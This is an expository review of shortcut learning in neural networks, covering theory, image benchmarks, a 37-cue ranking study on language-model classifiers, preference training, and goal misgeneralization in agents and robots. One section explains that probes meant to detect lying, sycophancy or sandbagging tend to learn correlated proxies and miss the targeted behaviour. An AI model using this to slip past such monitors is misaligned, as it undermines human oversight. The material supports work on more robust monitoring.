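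These results show that networks use the background and the smile more than their predictivity justifies. Hermann and colleagues infer that both are more available than the intended cue. To test this for backgrounds, they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise. Each change made networks rely more on the bird. The effect also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on the new task. However, a blurred or partly removed background can be harder to identify as land or water, so some of these changes may have reduced the background's predictivity as well as its availability. The circles and squares avoid this problem because enlarging a circle doesn't change its colour.

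### How much more available the shortcut has to be

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for the bias. They used the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are from a network's point of view. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as predicting each new label from the labels of similar training inputs, with this kernel as the measure of similarity. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the difference in sensitivity to the two cues has the same sign as

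$$a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_c$ are the amplifications. The bias therefore favors the shortcut when

$$\frac{a_s}{a_c} > \frac{\mu_c}{\mu_s}.$$

The product $a\mu$ is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class centre, measured along that cue in the input. By this condition, the network leans towards the cue that puts the two classes further apart. (For a language model, the corresponding distance might be the one between activations for the cue's two values.)

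For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the ratio of the means is $1.2816 / 1.0364 \approx 1.24$, so the shortcut needs about 24% more amplification than the core cue. The required advantage grows as the shortcut becomes less predictive:

| Shortcut predictivity | Mean $\mu_s$ | Amplification needed relative to a core cue of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.282 | more than 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.036 | 1.24 |
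| 0.80 | 0.842 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.524 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.253 | 5.06 |

The theorem treats the network as extremely wide, replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic formula, and assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to their centre. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the table, because if the examples clustered that tightly, both cues would predict the label almost perfectly and there would be no difference between 0.85 and 0.90 to trade against amplification. The two sensitivities also agree in their first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but is little guide to its size. The figure of 1.24 follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test it as a threshold.

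A companion theorem states that linear networks have no such bias, but its measure of sensitivity cannot detect a bias in these networks. Sensitivity is how much the learned function changes, apart from its overall size, when a cue is rescaled. In the linear case, the approximation leaves a function with only one component, so only its size can change, and the sensitivity is zero for both cues, whichever the network uses. Yet that component gives $z_s$ and $z_c$ weights proportional to $a^2\mu$, which favors the amplified cue. The experiments are better evidence that trained linear networks are nearly unbiased.

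### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the same kernel to explain when a network learns each cue. The kernel has eigenfunctions, patterns of output that a wide network learns independently of each other. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the share of a pattern that the network has not yet learned by time $t$ is

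$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

By the time the network has learned 99% of one pattern, it has learned only about 37% of another whose eigenvalue is a tenth as large.

Lim and colleagues modelled the training data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In a linear network, patterns that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so a cue that most examples share gets learned first. It can also keep more influence at the end of training. If the cluster centres lie at right angles, each at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data gets a final weight of

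$$\frac{\pi}{V + \pi},$$

where $V$ is the average variance within clusters. With $V = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05, a ratio of about 6.5. With $V = 0.01$ the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The assumption of tight clusters that Hermann and colleagues made would therefore hide most of this effect, and Lim and colleagues note that real image data are not tightly clustered.

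This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the two papers compare the network with different things. Lim and colleagues derive the weights of the best linear fit to the training distribution. Hermann and colleagues would subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on a cue from the network's, so a network that matches the best linear fit would show little or no bias. Lim and colleagues count any strong influence of the majority cue as shortcut learning, even when the training data justify it.

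As the spectral decoupling penalty grows in a linear network, the relative weights of the cues approach those of a network trained with squared error, which still favors the majority cue. Limiting a network's confidence therefore can't remove every shortcut.

For real images, the researchers measured availability by how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA scored higher than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was expected. An experiment with small patches in the corners of digit images is more convincing because they set the shortcut themselves. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026)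 similarly argues that networks first learn whatever varies most in the raw data. In its version of Colored MNIST, the two colours alone accounted for 25.4% of the variance.

### The amount of data and the type of network

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one cue to another. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed cost $L$ for the rule itself and a cost $D$ for each label that the rule predicts imperfectly, so for $N$ examples the total is $L + ND$. A complex but more predictive cue becomes the cheaper choice once

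$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits per label, the classifier should switch to it at 10,000 examples. In a fully ambiguous training set, the complex rule saves nothing, so the classifier never switches.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on digits with colours and small watermarks, varying how predictive and how complex the cues were. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, though the networks switched gradually. When the watermarks were the most predictive cue but took many examples to learn, networks used digit shape at intermediate amounts of data and moved to the watermarks with more, so more data did not always help. To estimate $L$, the researchers trained networks on one cue at a time and measured how quickly they learned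 it, much as Lovering and colleagues did for language models. Their account therefore predicts the choice from how easy each cue is to learn, but doesn't explain what makes a cue easy.

Which cue a classifier learns depends partly on the type of network. Paren built cues from strings of bits, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the cue less available, and random errors make it less predictive. Transformers handled errors better than fully connected networks did, but handled long strings worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so architecture may not account for the whole difference. In another test, five easy cues were each right 60% of the time and a sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network usually failed to use the sixth cue when it was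 ten or more bits long, although they fitted the training set almost perfectly.

### How reliable a cue is early in training

A network's earlier training also affects which cue it uses. In the shape and texture experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, training a network with random textures first made it follow shape later. The paper also measured how long such a benefit lasts. The researchers laid one of ten semi-transparent textures over each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They varied how often the texture matched the category in the first stage of training, then made it always match in the second. The table gives the share of conflict images that the networks classified by the object, averaged over two convolutional networks.

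| Texture matched in first stage | Before second stage | After one pass through the second-stage data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Networks relied less on texture when it had been less reliable in initial training, but one pass through ambiguous data removed most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture on every conflict image. Even the best networks recognized the objects poorly to begin with, which probably made what they had learned easy to overwrite. The benefit lasted longer on digits with textured strokes. After one pass of fine-tuning on data that favored texture, a small attention-based network followed the digit in 95.4% of conflicts if texture had matched the digit only 25% of the time in initial training, and in 48.0% if it had always matched.

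Degrading the images in the first stage was less effective at preventing reliance on texture than making the texture unreliable. Networks that started with degraded images in which the texture still matched every label almost always followed the texture, because degrading an image can leave the texture easier to see than the object.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns the reverse, the probability of an input given a label, $p(x \mid y)$. To classify an input, it calculates how probable the input would be under each label and picks the label that maximises

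$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the labels, but a generative classifier must also model the rest of the input.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the two approaches on five benchmarks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Their generative classifiers were diffusion models for images, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and language models for text, which read a marker for the class before the text. They trained all the models from scratch. The table shows each model's accuracy on ordinary test data and on a second set, which is either the group of examples where that model did worst or data from a new source.

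| Benchmark | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Hard test: standard | Hard test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

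The generative classifiers did better on every hard test, but "avoid" in the title is too strong. They still did much worse on the hardest groups than on average, and on toxic comments they lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained with the classes balanced scored 68.9% on the hard test, almost the same as the generative classifier's score.

The gradients support the starvation account. In the toxic-comment classifier, gradients from examples that fit the shortcut soon shrank under ordinary training but stayed large under generative training. Li and colleagues also trained the same transformer with the class marker either before or after the text. With the marker after the text, the model learned to predict both the text and the label, but accuracy on the worst group was only 35.4%, compared with 61.4% when the marker came first. The improvement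 therefore depended on using the label to predict the text, not just on learning to model the text.

Hermann and colleagues describe the tendency to learn shortcuts as a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures. This claim is too broad, because the matched comparison used a deep nonlinear transformer in both cases and changed only the training objective. Paren also cites work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who designed activation functions that make networks prefer complex rules. The kernel theorem still holds because it applies to networks with a standard activation function that learn to predict the label from the input.

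The training objective matters even for linear classifiers. In a simple simulation, Li and colleagues compared LDA, a generative method, with logistic regression, which learns the label directly. The core cue separated the classes perfectly, and the shortcut was right 90% of the time. Logistic regression gave the shortcut substantial weight until it had thousands of examples, while LDA gave it almost none with as few as 16. But when they made the core cue noisier, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard tests.

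Hermann and colleagues also use LDA, as the optimal classifier against which they measure bias, so the two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Amplifying a cue increases the distance between the class centres and the spread within each class by the same factor, so LDA's answers stay the same, given enough data. A deep generative classifier only approximates this behaviour. Waterbirds and CelebA also contain some training examples whose label fits only one cue, so the benchmarks do not establish which cue such a classifier would follow if every label fit both.

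## Ranking text features in language-model classifiers

Most earlier studies compared a few cues at a time, which leaves open whether one ranking of cues holds across all pairings. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* (2026), the post with the Spanish code and English prose, reports a test of 37 text cues in almost every possible pairing. A single number per cue predicted which cue would win in more than 90% of pairs.

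The researchers did part of the work with an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The scaffold is a program that lets language models carry out experiments. People designed the experiments and wrote the post, and the AI mostly followed instructions.

### 37 cues and 1,326 contests

Each cue has two values, such as Spanish and English. The cues fall into five groups.

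| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface | Contains code or not; full of exact numbers or not |
| Style | Spanish or English; confident or hedged; formal or casual |
| Structure | Tells a story or explains a topic; argues a thesis or describes neutrally |
| Content and behaviour | Makes a false claim or stays accurate; gives harmful or benign advice; flatters a user's mistake or corrects it |
| Inserted marks | All capitals or not; leetspeak (4 for "a", 3 for "e") or not; contains the word "walnut" or not |

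The 37 cues form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build all four combinations of values for 663 of them. They ran each of those pairs twice, which gave 1,326 contests. For language and format, one run trains a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose and tests it on English code and Spanish prose. The other run swaps the training and test combinations.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the passages from instructions specifying the topic and the value of each cue. A short program applied mechanical changes such as leetspeak. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labeled every passage for each cue separately, to check that it belonged in its cell. Both classes in a contest covered the same topics, so a classifier could not separate them by topic. The researchers matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells, so length could have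 been an extra cue. It probably mattered little, because it predicted the winner only 53% of the time. Topic and paragraph layout each predicted the winner 50% of the time.

The main results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion weights. The researchers turned it into a classifier in three ways. First, they fine-tuned all its weights on a prompt that shows a passage and asks for the answer X or Y. They also trained two linear probes on the original model's activations. One probe used the average over every token in the passage, and the other used only the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

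### From contests to a rating

The score of a contest between cues $A$ and $B$, written $d(A,B)$, is the average log-odds over the two unseen cells. It is positive if the classifier follows $A$ and negative if it follows $B$. The score is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The researchers then looked for one strength $s$ per cue such that

$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

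The difference between two cues' strengths predicts how much the classifier favors one over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. If language had a strength of 12 and format a strength of 4, the classifier should favor language by 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the differences matter. The researchers chose the strengths that gave the smallest total squared error. When nearly every cue is compared with every other, this is close to ranking the cues by their average margin.

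Giving each cue a single strength might not explain the results for every pair. If language beat format, format beat tone and tone beat language, for example, no set of strengths would fit. To test the rating, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the predicted margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
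| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The last row shows that very few triplets of features form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each feature had an even chance of winning every contest, a quarter of all triplets would form a cycle.

The rating is more informative about which feature wins than about the margin. At a margin of 5 nats, a classifier already gives its preferred label a probability above 99%, and decisive contests often had margins of 10 nats or more. A classifier that favors language by 10 nats will give practically the same answers as one that favors it by 20.

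The order was also similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the researchers repeated the test with two larger Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-2-7B, which had different pretraining data. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the original model on prompts in a chat format, 91 of 100 pairs had the same winner. These checks make it unlikely that the order is a quirk of one small model. They are less informative about whether the order depends on how Claude Haiku expressed each cue, because if Haiku wrote flattery subtly, every model would have read the same subtle text.

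### Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness near the bottom

Leetspeak and language are among the strongest cues, and both affect almost every word in a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and whether the writer mentions being an AI are among the weakest.

This is a problem for anyone who trains a classifier to monitor a language model, because the classifier is likely to learn whatever accompanies the property they care about instead of the property itself. The researchers give the example of sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. A developer without natural examples might have to produce them by some special procedure, and a probe trained on these might learn to recognise the procedure. Or suppose that a model rarely flatters users unless it notices that they want reassurance. A classifier meant to detect sycophancy may then detect users who want reassurance, and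 miss the cases where the model flatters someone else.

Lying's low rank has several possible causes, and the study doesn't separate them well. Lying may be harder to detect because a passage counts as lying if it contains a single false claim, whereas leetspeak changes the spelling throughout. The labels for lying are also only as reliable as the two Claude models' judgement, whereas a program applied leetspeak without error. Mislabeled passages would make lying a slightly worse predictor, so its low rank could reflect lower predictivity as well as lower availability. A model with 1.7 billion weights may also be bad at recognising falsehoods.

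A test with Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times larger, partly supports the last explanation. All the safety-related cues became stronger under fine-tuning, with harmfulness gaining much more than the others. They mostly remained weak compared with other cues, and the larger size helped probes less than it helped fine-tuning.

The strength of some cues depended on which layer's activations the probe read. Language was strong in the early layers, strongest in the late ones, and much weaker in the middle. Whether a passage argues for a thesis showed the opposite pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the middle layers represent more abstract properties. Lying, sycophancy and mentions of being an AI ranked near the bottom at every depth, although the rank of harmfulness varied more.

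### Why a probe follows the cue that moves activations more

For the probe that averages over the passage, a short derivation explains why one number per cue works so well. Suppose that each cue shifts the average activation by a fixed vector, whatever the value of the other cue. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the difference between the average activations for the two values of cue $A$, and $\mathbf{b}$ the same for cue $B$. If $i$ and $j$ are the values of the two cues, each $+1$ or $-1$, the average activation of a passage is

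$$\mathbf{h}_{ij} = \mathbf{m} + \frac{i}{2}\,\mathbf{a} + \frac{j}{2}\,\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the midpoint of all four cells.

In the ambiguous training set, class X has $i = j = +1$ and class Y has $i = j = -1$, so the centres of the classes differ by $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. The researchers used strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. Such a probe approximately measures how far an activation lies along the line between the two centres,

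$$g(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}) \cdot (\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{m}),$$

and answers X if the result is positive. For the unseen combination with $i = +1$ and $j = -1$,

$$g = \frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}) \cdot (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(|\mathbf{a}|^2 - |\mathbf{b}|^2\right).$$

The two products of $\mathbf{a}$ with $\mathbf{b}$ cancel. If $\mathbf{a}$ is longer than $\mathbf{b}$, the probe predicts X, the label that cue $A$ implies. In the other unseen cell, the margin has the opposite sign and the probe predicts Y, again the label that $A$ implies. As in the rating, the margin is one number for $A$ minus one number for $B$, so a cue's strength is proportional to the square of its vector's length.

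For example, let $\mathbf{a} = (3, 0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (0, 2)$, with the midpoint at zero. The centre of class X is $(1.5, 1)$, the centre of class Y is $(-1.5, -1)$, and the probe's direction is $(3, 2)$.

| Passage | Activation | Probe's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class X | (1.5, 1) | 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 | X |
| Training, class Y | (−1.5, −1) | −4.5 − 2 = −6.5 | Y |
| Unseen, A implies X and B implies Y | (1.5, −1) | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | X |
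| Unseen, A implies Y and B implies X | (−1.5, 1) | −4.5 + 2 = −2.5 | Y |

The probe follows the vector of length 3 in both unseen cells, but less confidently than on the training passages. The score in the unseen cells would still be 2.5 even if the vectors were not at right angles. Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for which cue a wide network favors, and it is also a difference of squared distances.

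The derivation makes strong simplifications. It discards word order by averaging, and it treats the effects of two cues on the activations as additive, which they are not. Even so, the measured length of a cue's vector was a good predictor of the cue's strength for the probe, including for odd cues such as a random string of characters.

Vector length predicted the results of fine-tuning less well. Its rank correlation with strength was 0.63 when the researchers averaged the activations over the passage, and 0.85 when they took them from the last token of the prompt. Inserted marks in particular were much stronger under fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the average. If a mark shifts one token's activations by a vector of length 15, the average over a 150-token passage moves by only 0.1 (ignoring any effect on later tokens), but a fine-tuned model can learn to look for that one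 token. The researchers suggested an explanation of this kind but did not confirm it.

The probe and the fine-tuned model often choose different cues. The rank correlation between the cue strengths in the two is 0.63. It was 0.87 for the first 21 cues the researchers tried, and fell when they added more inserted marks and safety-related cues. The probe takes less compute than fine-tuning, but a developer can't safely use it to find out what a fine-tuned classifier would learn from the same data.

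### What changes the winner

The researchers tried four ways of getting a classifier to use the weaker cue. The simplest was to name that cue in the prompt instead of mentioning two unexplained categories. For example, the prompt told the model to classify passages by how many exact figures they contain and to ignore everything else. Under fine-tuning, this moved the classifier towards the named cue in a large majority of cases. The classifier relied less on a few of the strongest cues when the prompt named them, perhaps because they had little left to gain. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even when the cue was lying.

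Naming the cue had almost no effect on the probe, although the instruction came before the passage and could influence how the model processed every later word. This may be because an instruction that shifts the activations of all passages by the same amount changes only $\mathbf{m}$, which cancels in the derivation. To help the probe, the instruction would have to lengthen the vector for the named cue or shorten the other one. The activations of the passage hardly changed, so the instruction affected the model's answers much more than its representation of the text.

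The second method was to add counterexamples. For both fine-tuning and probes, their effect depended on their number, not their share of the training set. The experiments with RoBERTa could not test this because the training sets were all about the same size. The result makes sense if ordinary examples stop affecting the weights once the classifier fits them, as in gradient starvation. If so, a developer with a huge ambiguous dataset may need no more counterexamples than one with a small dataset.

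The third method adds another cell to the training data. If format is the intended cue, the developer adds English code labeled X to the Spanish code and English prose, and tests only on Spanish prose. Across all 663 pairs, the extra cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended cue, typically by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, this was enough for the classifier to label the fourth cell correctly.

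The remaining failures are less surprising than they look, because three cells still fit more than one rule:

| Passage | Label in training | "Code" rule | "Spanish or code" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | X | X | X |
| English prose | Y | Y | Y |
| English code | X | X | X |
| Spanish prose | none | Y | X |

A classifier that strongly favors language as a cue can keep using it and add code as a second cue for answering X, which fits all three training cells but still gets Spanish prose wrong. The method failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended cue. Most of these failures involved safety-related cues such as lying. When the shortcut was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak, the third cell made hardly any difference.

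The fourth method intensified the weaker cue, which the researchers could do for 33 of the 37 cues. For lying, they replaced passages containing a false claim with passages in which every sentence is false. In one of these, underground clockwork engines cause the tides. A classifier that had learned emotional tone labeled this passage "not emotional" by a margin of 5.6 nats, despite its false claims.

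| Effect of greater intensity | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the weaker cue | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Effect on the winner | Changed in 58% of near-ties | Changed in 1 of 663 contests |

Greater intensity shifted the fine-tuning results by 6.7 nats when the two cues were nearly tied and by 2.2 nats when one clearly won, so it changed results mainly when the cues were about equally strong. Its effect on the probe was tiny, which is evidence against the idea that lying is a weak cue only because a single false claim takes up so little of the passage. If that were the reason, a passage full of false claims should have moved the average activations much more.

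These results favor fine-tuning over a probe for a classifier that has to work on ambiguous data. The fine-tuned model's behavior changes with an instruction, more intense examples and, for safety-related cues, a larger base model. The probe mostly reflects how the base model already represents the text.

### Where the rating fails

According to the rating, the same feature should win whichever two cells the classifier trains on. It usually did, but there were exceptions. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones classified by mood. When the moods were swapped, so that the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, the fine-tuned model classified by confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature won between sycophancy and hedging, and between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses.

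These reversals happened almost only under fine-tuning, which fits the derivation. When the correlation is reversed, the probe's direction becomes $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}$, and its score for a passage with $i = j = +1$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}) \cdot (\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(|\mathbf{a}|^2 - |\mathbf{b}|^2\right),$$

the same as before. For fine-tuned models, the reversals were more common when the two cues had similar directions in the activations, but some pairs with similar directions showed no reversal. The researchers could not find out what decides it. One possibility is that some pairings create a third cue. Confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones differ in how positive they sound overall, for instance, while confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones differ less in this respect.

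Fine-tuning also became unreliable when two cues were about equally strong. In about 40% of such training runs, the model gave the same answer to nearly every passage and so used neither cue. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which cue the model favored. This makes results near the middle of the scale harder to interpret. A model that gives a constant answer scores about zero, so a failed run can look like a tie between the two cues.

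Another experiment used six cues at once and more than two classes. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less in this setting, to a degree that depended on which layer the probe used. A rating from contests between two cues may therefore not predict what happens in natural data, where many properties usually occur together.

The researchers rate the study's rigour slightly below that of a halfway update from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. They read the AI's reports, ran an automated reviewer and checked that the published code reproduces the main numbers, but they did not review the AI's code in detail. They worry most about the generated passages, of which they read only some. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story around an 80% chance of being right.

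The main result is that the order of the cues was almost perfectly consistent across hundreds of contests and several models. This seems more reliable than the position of any single cue. A mistake in the data could easily make lying look like a weaker cue than it is, but seems less likely to produce such a consistent order.

### From labels to behaviour

Language models and robots mostly do things other than label text, so the researchers checked whether a model relies on the same cues when it learns a behaviour, such as writing cheerfully in response to one class of passage and gloomily in response to the other. When one cue was clearly stronger, the behaviour always depended on the same cue as the label. On a scale where 1 means that the behaviour always follows that cue and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 for direct preference optimisation (DPO),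 which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Refusing requests scored 0.83, expressing caution 0.60 and disclosing information 0.56. Reward models, which learn to score answers, also picked up the stronger cue when quality and style went together. Most of these checks used only the first 21 cues and left out pairs of cues with similar strength, so they support the general order of the cues much better than its details.

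Preference training can also put weight on a shortcut even when the intended cue is a better guide. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for DPO in a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their properties. More data from the same source does not remove the weight. The paper's remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in possible shortcuts and labels one of them better at random. The model does best on these pairs by scoring both answers equally, which it can do only by giving the shortcuts less weight. In one experiment, a small Llama model was fine-tuned to choose between hotels on price, distance and rating, while irrelevant details such as lobby size nearly always favored the same hotel as those three cues. Accuracy was 92% while this correlation held, 74% without it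 and 64% when it was reversed. With ties, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%. A model that used only the irrelevant details would have got almost everything wrong in the reversed test, so even the model trained without ties relied more on the intended cues. Ties can reduce reliance on shortcuts that nobody has identified, provided that some of the pairs differ in them, but in this experiment the researchers knew the shortcuts and chose pairs with a large contrast. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), reports similar reductions in shortcut reliance with fewer ties, by selecting the most useful ones, for instance those where the model's scores for the two answers differ most.

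Agents that learn from rewards can face the same ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether the agents were heading for the end wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. In a maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour over shape as many image classifiers do. Counting coins alone would hide much of this behaviour, because agents often hit the coin by accident. In a later repeat, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline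 agent in 56%. Counterexamples helped here too, as placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level.

For robots that take spoken or written instructions, the intended cue is the instruction, and the shortcut can be anything visible that correlates with the task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot-control models on two simulated tasks, each always filmed from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. Three of the models attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% to 100% of trials. Another, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of trials. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language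 made it take the shortcut. The researchers then tried "task scrubbing", which keeps altering a model's visual features during training so that they no longer reliably indicate the task. For one model, π0, this cut the shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised success from 0% to 48%. On a real robot arm, a variant of SmolVLA that had always followed the cup's colour and the background stopped doing so after scrubbing and succeeded in every swapped trial. However, π0.5 still took the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs. The researchers also chose the strength of the scrubbing using results on the swapped combinations, which a developer with only ambiguous data would not have. Linear probes could still identify the task from the scrubbed visual features, so the models still encoded the shortcut even though they had stopped relying on it.

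## What else can cause failure on unseen combinations

A classifier can get an unseen combination wrong without relying on a shortcut. The combination may be so unfamiliar that the classifier's answers become erratic. The classifier may have been unable to learn the intended cue, or it may need both cues together. Any of these would lower its accuracy on Spanish prose and English code, and each needs a different control.

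### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks often do badly on new kinds of input, so a classifier may fail on unseen combinations from confusion rather than reliance on a shortcut. Its errors help to distinguish the two. A confused classifier should scatter its errors over the wrong labels, while one that follows a shortcut should keep giving the label that the shortcut indicates. With only two labels, every wrong answer matches the shortcut, so the errors must be judged by how many there are. A classifier that guesses, or always gives the same answer, gets about half the examples in the two unseen cells right, so accuracy far below 50% points to the shortcut.

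In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) used ten labels and images of black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of photographs, so the background alone predicted the label. One test reused these photographs but reassigned each set to a digit at random. The other used photographs that had not appeared in training.

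New background photographs caused fewer errors than reshuffled ones, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar backgrounds caused the errors. With four backgrounds per digit, LeNet, a small convolutional network, correctly classified 37.5% of the images with reshuffled backgrounds and 45.7% of those with new ones. When Hidayat averaged the predictions of eight such networks, the figures rose to 42.1% and 67.6%. Unlike a new photograph, which is associated with no digit, a reshuffled one is usually associated with the wrong digit.

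Hidayat also measured how often the answer matched the digit that the background had appeared with in training. This rate was close to 100% with very few backgrounds per digit. With eight backgrounds per digit, a single network had a rate of 26.9% and an accuracy of 71.3%, while the average of eight networks had a rate of 16.3% and an accuracy of 88.4%.

The last pair of figures adds up to 104.7%. An answer can match both the digit and the background only if they agree, so at least 4.7% of the reshuffled images must have kept a matching background. A random reassignment of ten sets leaves one in its old place on average, which would be 10% of the images. If the networks classified all of these correctly, the answers break down as follows:

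| Answer, with eight backgrounds per digit | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| Wrong, matches the background | 16.9% | 6.3% |
| Wrong, matches neither cue | 11.8% | 5.3% |

On this estimate, about two fifths of the single network's errors matched neither cue, so confusion may account for some of them. But random errors would match the background only one time in nine, so the background clearly had an effect.

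### A cue the model cannot learn

A network that can't recognise digits can only use the background. To check that LeNet could recognise them, Hidayat trained it on digits without backgrounds, a control like those of Warstadt and colleagues. It reached about 94% accuracy.

This control is slightly too easy, because a black silhouette is harder to make out against a photograph. The results with more backgrounds show more convincingly that a LeNet could learn digits in front of photographs. Once each digit had 32 or more backgrounds, the background was harder to memorise, and a single LeNet classified over 91% of the reshuffled images correctly.

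Learning the intended cue also depended on the network and the training method. With eight backgrounds per digit, two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% on the reshuffled images. LeNet did 33 points worse when Hidayat trained it with cross-entropy instead of squared error. So a control that shows one network can learn a cue doesn't show that another network can, or even that the same network can with a different loss.

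Some of the larger networks failed to learn the training task. Hidayat excluded results with less than 90% accuracy on ordinary test images, which removed half of one network's results at 64 backgrounds per digit. This makes sense because a network that has not learned the task cannot show which cue it used. However, the exclusion may bias the comparison between networks.

### Needing both cues together

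A classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose could learn to answer X only when a passage is both Spanish and code. It would label both training combinations correctly and answer Y to both unseen ones, Spanish prose and English code. Its average log-odds on the unseen combinations could be zero, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Hidayat notes a similar limitation of the follow rate, since a network can use the background without answering with the background's digit.

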